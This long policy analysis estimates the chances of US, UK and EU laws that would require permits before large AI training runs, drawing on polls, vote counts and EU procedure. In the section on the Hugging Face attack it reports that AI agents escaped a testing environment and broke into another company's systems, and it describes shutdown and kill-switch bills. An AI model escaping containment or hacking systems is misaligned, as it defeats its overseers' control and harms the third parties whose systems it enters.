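Polls show less support for AI regulation in general than for many specific safeguards. A Vanderbilt University survey found that 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The word "regulation" may remind people of bureaucracy, while a safety test is easy to picture and approve of.

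Concern about AI is a poor guide to views on training permits, because people may worry about harms that permits would do little to prevent, such as chatbots making children lazy. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57 per cent rate AI's risks to society as high. When asked why, 27 per cent of this group mentioned the loss of human skills and connections, and 17 per cent mentioned doubts about controlling AI.

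### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British polls give similar results but cover fewer policies. In 2023, Axios reported that 62 per cent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. A later survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 per cent would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it.

The strongest British figures come from a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In the poll, 87 per cent of respondents backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent backed a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The ban, which is closer to a training permit than the safety requirement is, got 27 points less support.

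In 2024, 84 per cent of Europeans surveyed by Eurobarometer, the EU's main public survey, thought that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Neither this question nor the British ones mention approval before training, so there is no direct evidence that Europeans want permits more than Americans do.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
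| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely US voters | Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 63% to 17% against no regulation; 21% to 66% against guardrails |
| AI Policy Institute, for Transformer | 19–21 January 2025; 1,228 Americans | Release only after a government board certifies safety precautions | 73% to 7% against no regulation |
| Verasight | Published July 2026; 1,690 US adults | Independent review before deployment; federal power to block a risky system | 89%; 80% |
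| Gallup and SCSP, reported by Vigers and Lall | 25 April–5 May 2025; US adults | Safety rules even at the cost of speed | 80% for rules; 9% for speed |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026; US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast"; 27% "about right"; 8% "too slow" |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; US adults | Pace of AI development | 63% "too quickly"; 19% "about the right pace"; 2% "too slowly" |
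| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | Whether to slow or stop AI | Most would slow it; very few would stop it |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 US adult citizens | Whether government has done enough to regulate AI | 65% "too little" |
| YouGov, for ControlAI | January 2025; British adults | Proof of safety before release; ban on smarter-than-human AI | 87%; 60% |

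### How often majority opinion becomes law

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the US government did over the following four years. The government made about 30 per cent of the changes that a narrow majority wanted, and about 43 per cent of those that 80 per cent wanted. In Monroe's *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993* (1998), policy matched the majority view in 55 per cent of cases, but in only 45 per cent of those where the majority wanted change.

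For a training permit, 43 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. No poll has shown that 80 per cent of Americans want one. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals that politicians are already debating, and many of these would change less than a new licensing system for a major industry would. Congress has about three years, rather than four, before the end of 2029, and the president opposes binding rules.

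Gilens and Page also found that the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on policy once the study controlled for the influence of wealthy people and interest groups. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to separate their influence. This dispute doesn't affect the raw success rates.

A policy with majority support is more likely to become law when voters consider the issue important, because legislators have more to fear from ignoring a majority that votes on it. Lax and Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), studied 39 policies and found that state law matched majority opinion only about half the time. The importance voters attached to an issue was among the strongest influences on whether law and opinion matched.

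The best evidence of how much AI matters to voters is an NBC News exit poll from November 2026, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (cited in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 per cent chose "crucial" and 33 per cent chose "major".

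Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that AI and data centres came last of the five issues in the poll, at 56 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for government corruption and 89 for the cost of living. The 56 per cent figure combines two subjects and doesn't show what voters wanted done about either. It would include both a voter worried about her electricity bill and one who wants more data centres for their tax revenue.

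AI was therefore a real election issue but not a leading one. Its importance may grow, and 74 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll expected it to. A shocking incident could speed this up, but the US experience with gun laws suggests that even strong public attention may produce only a modest law. In April 2013, four months after the Newtown school shooting, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun sales, yet the Senate bill got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In June 2022, a month after the Uvalde school shooting, Congress passed a narrower law with stricter checks on buyers under 21. After an AI disaster, legislators might similarly find it easier to agree on an emergency stop order than on a permit for every large training run.

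### What the data-centre votes were about

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on the day of the midterms. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that they sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, although some counts were not final. Ohio had 21 of the measures. They included bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and requirements for a local vote before construction.

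Such measures control where companies build and how much power they use. Both are only loosely related to the size of a training run. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. If each H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a site just under the limit could run more than 16,000 of them. At the rate assumed earlier, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three weeks. The ban would allow a data centre large enough for a training run that the Sanders–Casar bill would stop.

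Most opponents give local reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. In RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, compared with 21 per cent who chose job losses.

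Views of AI still play some part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. This doesn't show which opinion came first, since someone angry about a noisy data centre may come to dislike AI as a result.

A question-wording experiment in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives better evidence. It found that 57 per cent of voters would ban new data centres in their community if the alternative was to allow them with no rules for AI. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative included AI guardrails on safety, security, transparency and jobs, which did nothing about power bills or noise. About a third of the support for a local ban therefore depended on the lack of rules for AI,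 and the guardrails that reduced that support would let developers train without asking permission.

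## How a US permit law could pass, and what stands in the way

On illustrative assumptions, the United States has about a 6 per cent chance of adopting a training permit law by the end of 2029. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 could pass one through the House on their own, but they would need four Republican votes in the Senate. Donald Trump, who opposes mandatory AI rules, would then have to sign it, or Democrats would need many more Republican votes to override his veto. His term ends on 20 January 2029, which would leave his successor less than a year to sign a law before the deadline.

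### From committee to final vote

A bill starts in committee, where the chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Democrats will chair every committee from January. A new version of the Sanders–Casar bill would probably return to the Senate Commerce and House Oversight committees. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, wants strong federal standards and independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), but neither is a permit requirement.

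Committees may also compete for jurisdiction over AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A bill creating a new department would affect several committees, and each could delay it.

A bill that leaves committee needs 218 votes to pass the House if all members vote. Commander (2026), in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, counts 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans as of 3 December. Some of these results aren't final. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reports that two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December and that Minnesota will certify its closest race on 8 December. Democrats have 56 Senate seats, including two held by members who caucus with the party, according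 to Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*.

A minority of senators can block the final vote on most bills with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 0 (42 Democrats could vote no) |
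| End of debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| House override | 290 | 260 | 30 |

If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, overriding a veto in the House would take 28 Republican votes. Wiblin used an early count of 250 Democrats, which would have put the number at 40.

A veto override would be harder in the Senate, where it would take 11 Republican votes, a quarter of the party's senators, than in the House, where it would take 30, about a sixth of the party's representatives. These counts optimistically assume that every Democrat votes yes. If a tenth of Democrats in each chamber voted no, supporters would need 10 Republican senators to end debate, and 17 Republican senators and 56 Republican representatives to override a veto.

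Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach for AI legislation in general, and he names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have pushed for action. But Hawley's bill would let officials test models, not block their release. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut a system down, and the Senate blocked it in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A senator who supports a shutdown button may still oppose a federal office that decides who can train a model.

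The Democratic leadership hasn't made permits a priority either. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has cited Lori Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability for their makers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres.

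Republicans who support a bill may also refuse to override their own president's veto. In January 2026, the House voted on Trump's veto of a Colorado water pipeline bill that both chambers had passed without opposition. Only about 35 Republicans voted to override, and the veto stood.

A permit law would count as adopted once it was signed, but developers might not need a permit for some time. The new office would have to publish draft rules, take comments and issue final rules, which often takes more than a year. Companies could also sue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, which represents large technology companies, has already warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". One likely argument is that a permit restrains speech in advance, because some American courts have treated computer code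 as a form of speech. A judge could suspend the permit requirement during the case, but the law would still count as adopted.

### The president's position

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but nothing in the framework applies before training.

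Section 3(c) adds that officials can't use that section to set up compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models at any stage from development to distribution, which includes training. But the clause doesn't limit Congress, a later order or agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Trump or his successor could also revoke the order at any time, so it shows what the administration wanted in June 2026 but is only a weak legal obstacle.

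The administration again chose a voluntary approach on September 29, when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't require government consent to a training run. Opponents of legislation can now present it as an alternative, though that argument would be much weaker if a signatory broke its promises and caused harm.

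Trump's public statements have been more hostile than the order. According to Roll Call, he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also claimed the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This suggests he objects more to limits set by Congress than to government power over the companies.

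Trump could still make a deal with the Democratic Congress. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). Bernie Sanders thinks Trump can be persuaded on AI safety because he "changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). Trump could accept incident reporting or more money for testing without contradicting his order, but a permit is one of the few policies the order disclaims by name.

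### China, innovation and concentrated power

Republican leaders' most frequent objection is competition with China. Trump told technology executives in September that there would be a winner and a loser, and that he wanted to keep the American lead. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker until January, said companies could slow down if they wished, but the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. A slow or cautious permit office could have a similar effect on the largest training runs, though a permit law would not stop all training as a moratorium would.

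Wiblin replies that China may already be able to steal the weights of American models, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. If so, faster American training also helps China, and better security may protect the American lead more than speed does. He also favours stricter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers and might strengthen the American position in treaty talks. These measures weaken the China objection but don't remove it, because a permit would restrict American companies even if China didn't restrict its own.

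Opponents also fear lost innovation and revenue. AsiaOne reports that technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors expected the new Congress to slow AI development. CCIA wants a single national standard in place of many state laws. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The estimate is also of little use for judging permits, since a single national standard could include a permit requirement.

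Supporters of regulation can cite several company heads who have asked for it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the industry's increasingly urgent warnings with the lack of action in Washington. But the companies' proposals are weaker than a permit. Sam Altman endorsed a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for independent evaluators with the same access as employees. The evaluators could see a dangerous training run early, but they couldn't refuse permission for it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism and thinks that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off.

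The industry also funds both sides of the wider debate. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power by restricting the most powerful models to a few large companies and the state. Supporters reply that a high compute threshold would exempt small developers and that the cost of large runs already keeps most companies out. This answers the concern about small companies better than the one about the state. An official who can refuse permits can also favour political allies, and until January 2029 Trump would appoint the head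 of any new office. Some Democrats who want strict AI rules might hesitate to give his appointees that power.

### What the Hugging Face attack changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several bills followed:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Federal officials could step in if a system was causing harm.
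- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking AI agents and revoking their access.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would make it possible to sue the operators and developers of agents that hack into computers, according to Crowell & Moring.

The FRONTIER Act is probably not a response to the attack. Crowell & Moring dates its introduction to June, before the attack. Even if it was introduced on 23 July, as Broadband Breakfast reports, its sponsors would have had less than two weeks after the attack to write a long bill.

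Congress also began asking more questions. In October, senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases where their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond.

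These measures understandably deal with detection, shutdown and liability, since they followed an attack by models that already existed. A permit office might have required better containment before training, but legislators could more easily see how a shutdown order would have helped. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would intervene earlier. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, until federal safeguards are in place. The bill would create a training permit if officials then had to approve each large run.

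Wiblin believes that Jacob Coxon's resignation and the attack did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Coxon was an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin guesses that only another event at least as shocking could change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override a veto. He argues that after a severe incident, voters might want the government to interfere with AI companies, and politicians would stop trying to minimise the disruption. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, also thinks a crisis could overcome presidential opposition, and that legislation is much more likely than people expect.

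A crisis might not lead to permits. People would first have to agree that AI caused it. When outages hit Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, some experts warned of worse to come, but the administration denied that the incidents were linked and said its investigation had found no cyberattack. Even if the cause is clear, Congress could choose a narrower remedy. Wiblin himself expects campaigners to unite behind the slogan "ban superintelligence", and a ban without a route to approval would not be a training permit.

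### Ways around an ordinary bill

Democrats could attach a permit requirement to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as one of the 12 annual appropriations bills or the defence bill. A president has strong reasons not to veto these bills, but Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The override also enacted a law to coordinate federal AI research, but that law was uncontroversial and Trump had vetoed the bill for other reasons.

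A measure added to a larger bill usually needs support from the leaders of both parties. Johnson and Jeffries both want restrictions on chip exports in the current defence bill, for example, which gives those restrictions a good chance. By contrast, senators voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A permit requirement would probably meet organised opposition too.

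A permit requirement may be more likely to pass as part of a model security law. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful systems. Many Republicans who reject AI regulation would support a measure against Chinese espionage. If an official had to certify the security of each large run before it began, that would be a training permit, even if the law didn't call it one. A single certificate for the whole company would not count.

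#### Executive action

A president could also try to impose permits under existing law. President Biden based his 2023 notification requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry and collect information from it. It is much less clear that the Act lets the government forbid a training run until an official approves it. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. A permit rule based on an old statute would be vulnerable to challenge on this ground, while a new law that expressly required permits would not.

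Trump is also unlikely to choose this route without a crisis. His administration has already influenced model releases through informal requests, which are quicker than a formal rule and easier to withdraw.

#### A California law

Wiblin wants California to act until Congress does. A California permit would not count as US adoption, but it could affect much of the industry because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there.

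California would have to defend such a law against the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy under which federal regulation would override some state laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. But the threat of litigation may be enough to weaken state laws, since Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

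The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. A California permit law could then push companies to seek a uniform federal rule, though they would presumably lobby for one weaker than California's.

#### After the 2028 election

A new Congress meets on 3 January 2029 and a new president takes office on 20 January. The new president might not threaten a veto, but a permit bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate unless the Senate changed its rules.

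Time would also be short. President Obama took office in January 2009 with large majorities in both chambers and a financial crisis under way, but he didn't sign his health care law until March 2010 or his financial reform law until July 2010. Neither would have met a deadline at the end of his first year. A permit bill would have a better chance if Congress held hearings and agreed on a text in 2027 and 2028.

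### How often and how quickly such laws pass

In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced roughly 16,000 bills, and 274, or less than 2 per cent, became law. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, tracked more than 150 AI bills in the same Congress, and none became law. These figures somewhat understate a proposal's chances, because Congress often copies text from a failed bill into a larger one. Congress has also since passed AI legislation narrower than a permit law, including a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or generated by AI.

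States pass AI laws more often than Congress does. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to a federal permit law's chances, because one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office in most states, and many of the bills cover small matters.

Congress can act quickly after a disaster, as it did with drug regulation. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans. By June 1938, Congress had passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could sell the drug if officials did not object within a set period, so a similar rule for AI would not count as a training permit.

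Congress required positive approval only after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The West German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, and the American press took up the story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed the new law that October, 11 months after the withdrawal and 25 years after the first disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, so Congress had a bill ready when the scandal broke.

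Licensing took longer for nuclear power. A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress put nuclear technology under a government monopoly. It allowed private companies to apply for reactor licences only in 1954, and the first permits to build commercial power reactors followed in 1956. This is a weaker precedent for AI because the licences opened a closed field to private companies, whereas a training permit would restrict companies that are already free to train models.

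The two drug cases suggest that Congress could pass a permit law within a year of a disaster. But the president supported the new law in both cases, so neither shows that Congress could pass one if the president opposed it.

### An illustrative estimate

If a permit law has a chance p1 of adoption in 2027–2028 and, if not adopted by then, a chance p2 of adoption in 2029, its chance of adoption before 2030 is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

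For 2027–2028, the main uncertainty is whether an incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack happens early enough for Congress to respond. If s is the chance of such an incident, q the chance of a permit law after one, and b the chance of a permit law without one, then the chance of a permit law in this period is p1 = s × q + (1 − s) × b. For 2029, the chance is p2 = w × r, where w is the chance that the new president would sign a permit law and r is the chance that, under such a president, one is adopted that year.

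The inputs below are judgements, not measurements. They include adoption through a must-pass bill or a binding executive rule.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s: shocking incident in time | 25% | 50% | 75% | 4.8% to 7.5% |
| q: permit law after an incident | 2% | 6% | 15% | 4.2% to 10.5% |
| b: permit law without one | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% to 6.6% |
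| w: new president would sign | 30% | 50% | 65% | 5.0% to 7.0% |
| r: permit law in 2029 under that president | 2% | 6% | 15% | 4.2% to 10.5% |
| **Total with all inputs at this level** | **1.2%** | **6.2%** | **20.2%** | |

The middle value of q is 6 per cent, based on an assumed 40 per cent chance that a shocking incident leads to some binding federal law on advanced AI and a 15 per cent chance that such a law requires approval before training. The 15 per cent is low because most bills in Congress regulate release or allow emergency shutdowns. For r, an assumed 30 per cent chance of a major AI law in the new president's first year and a 20 per cent chance that it includes permits also give 6 per cent.

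With the middle inputs, p1 is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.005, or 3.25 per cent, and p2 is 0.5 × 0.06, or 3 per cent. The total is 1 − 0.9675 × 0.97, or about 6 per cent. The low and high totals are less plausible than the middle one because all five inputs would have to be off in the same direction.

The inputs q and r affect the total most. Both depend largely on whether a Congress that is ready to regulate AI chooses permits over something weaker. With the other inputs unchanged, the total falls to about 2 per cent if both are low and rises to about 15 per cent if both are high. Even if a shocking incident were certain, the middle estimate would rise only to about 9 per cent. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to whether the leading AI bills start to require approval before training than to the number of AI incidents or the general appetite for regulation.

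## The United Kingdom and the European Union

No president can veto a permit law in the United Kingdom or the European Union, but the British government or the European Commission would probably have to propose it, as they do nearly all major laws. Neither had proposed a training permit by early December 2026. The EU already regulates models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, so it could introduce a permit by amending an existing law.

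### What the EU requires above 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what people use AI for, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 51 presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since 2 August 2025, a developer who offers such a model in the EU has had four main duties:

- Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
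- Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce any systemic risks.
- Report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- Secure the model and the hardware behind it.

Developers whose models were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. A code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and notify the office within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

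Larch, the hypothetical developer with a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP planned for 1 March, would know well in advance that its model would pass the threshold. If it settled the size of the run on 10 January, it would have to notify the Commission by 24 January. It could then start on 1 March even if the Commission had not replied. It would have to assess the model's risks before offering it to European customers in the autumn.

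### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those don't settle whether the developer complies, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

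None of these rules requires a developer to get a permit before training a model. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. However, Commission guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, so a developer who intends to sell in Europe should assess risks from then on. A company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in Europe has no obligations to the Commission.

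The power to take a model off the European market resembles an emergency stop order, but it would not halt a training run in progress abroad.

### Whether delegated acts could add prior approval

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under a power in an existing law. For the AI Act, such a rule takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend this period by another three months. A permit requirement made this way would avoid most of the legislative process.

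The Act gives the Commission four such powers over general-purpose models. It can change the compute threshold, revise the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, specify the measurement and calculation methods developers use, and update the lists of documents they must keep. All four adjust existing duties. The EU treaties also limit delegated acts to the "non-essential elements" of a law, and a new duty to wait for official consent would be an essential element.

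The Commission can also set common rules for carrying out the existing duties if the code of practice proves inadequate. Such rules cannot create new duties, so the EU's courts would probably reject the argument that a developer can only "mitigate" the risks of training by waiting for approval. Prior approval therefore needs a new law or an amendment to the Act.

### How late a proposal could come

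Only the Commission can propose such a law. Parliament can ask for one if a majority of all its members agree, and so can a million citizens through a formal petition, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. After a proposal, Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. The Council normally needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 per cent of the population can block a law.

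In November 2023, the governments of the EU's three largest states, France, Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for the models behind chatbots and asked for codes of conduct instead. These states have nearly half of the EU's population, so they would need only one more state to block a permit law.

The AI Act took almost 38 months from proposal to signature. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June. It entered into force on 1 August. A permit law that moved at the same speed would have to be proposed by early November 2026 to be adopted before 2030.

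The practical deadline is earlier because of the European elections in June 2029. Parliament will probably hold its last votes in April, and bills it has not voted on by then lapse unless the new Parliament takes them up again. In 2019 and 2024, the new Commission did not take office until 1 December. The table shows how late a bill could be proposed and still reach a final vote in April 2029 if it moved as fast as each of four earlier laws.

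| Law | Proposal to completion | Time taken | Latest proposal at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 to Parliament's final vote, March 2024 | 35 months | May 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 to Parliament's final vote, July 2022 | 19 months | September 2027 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 to entry into force, July 2026 | 8 months | August 2028 |
| Covid certificate regulation | March 2021 to Parliament's final vote, June 2021 | 3 months | January 2029 |

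The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is the most realistic guide to how long a permit law would take. Like a permit law, it imposed new duties on large technology companies, which lobbied hard against some of them, whereas the Omnibus mostly relaxed duties and the Covid certificate was an emergency measure that governments wanted before the summer holidays. If a permit law took as long as the Digital Services Act, it would probably have to be proposed by September 2027. The Commission's own timetable is slower, since the 2024 Act schedules the first full review of its rules for August 2029.

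A shorter route would be for Parliament and the Council to add a permit clause to a future Commission proposal to amend the AI Act. The 10^25 threshold got into the Act this way. The Commission's 2021 text had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and negotiators agreed on the threshold that December. However, the Commission can withdraw a proposal that legislators have changed beyond recognition.

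### The Digital Omnibus and calls for stricter rules

EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, mostly to relax it. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move by a year to August 2028. The duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stayed in place.

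The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. EU legislators can therefore agree on a new prohibition within months, even in a bill meant to reduce burdens. A training permit would probably be harder to pass. The victims of such images are easy to identify, and hardly anyone defends the systems that make them. The harm that a permit would prevent has not happened yet, and some of Europe's own AI companies would oppose the requirement.

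The Commission's later proposals follow the same pattern. Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) describes the EU Kids Act, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026. It would impose safety duties on social networks, AI companions and general chatbots, and ban manipulative or addictive design. These rules cover children's use of finished products and would not affect training runs.

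Few calls for stricter control of the most powerful models include permits. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, signed a call for international "red lines" on the most dangerous AI uses and behaviours. ControlAI, the British group that campaigns against superintelligence, is working with legislators in other countries on bans, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Such bans alone would not meet the test for adoption.

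Opponents of a training permit will point to releases delayed or withheld under the existing rules. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, compared with the US. The strength of this objection depends on how the permit worked. If it covered only training in Europe, it would delay few releases, because companies train most leading models elsewhere. If the EU instead barred any model trained without its approval, wherever the training took place, the permit would influence far more training runs, and more companies might decide not to release their models in Europe.

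The first design clearly meets the test for adoption. Whether the second does is arguable, since a developer could still lawfully train without approval if it gave up its European customers.

### An estimate for the EU

The chance that the EU adopts a law before 2030 requiring consent to train the largest AI models might be roughly 1 per cent, the product of three estimates. There seems to be a 10 per cent chance that the Commission proposes, in time, a law regulating the training of these models and not only their sale, or that legislators add such rules to another proposal. That figure seems reasonable given the direction of the Omnibus and the Commission's lack of any plan for such a law. The chance that the law would require consent, and not just more reporting or testing, might be 30 per cent. If it did, Parliament and the Council might have a 35 per cent chance of agreeing on it before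 2030.

A reasonable range for the EU is about 0.2 per cent, using pessimistic inputs of 4, 20 and 20 per cent, to 4 per cent, using inputs of 20, 40 and 50 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is about the Commission.

A Commission proposal to require approval before training would change this estimate most. If the Commission made one by September 2027, the chance of adoption would rise to about 35 per cent. A serious incident in Europe would affect the estimate mainly by making such a proposal more likely, though the Commission might well use its new powers to restrict a model first.

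### Labour's promise of binding rules

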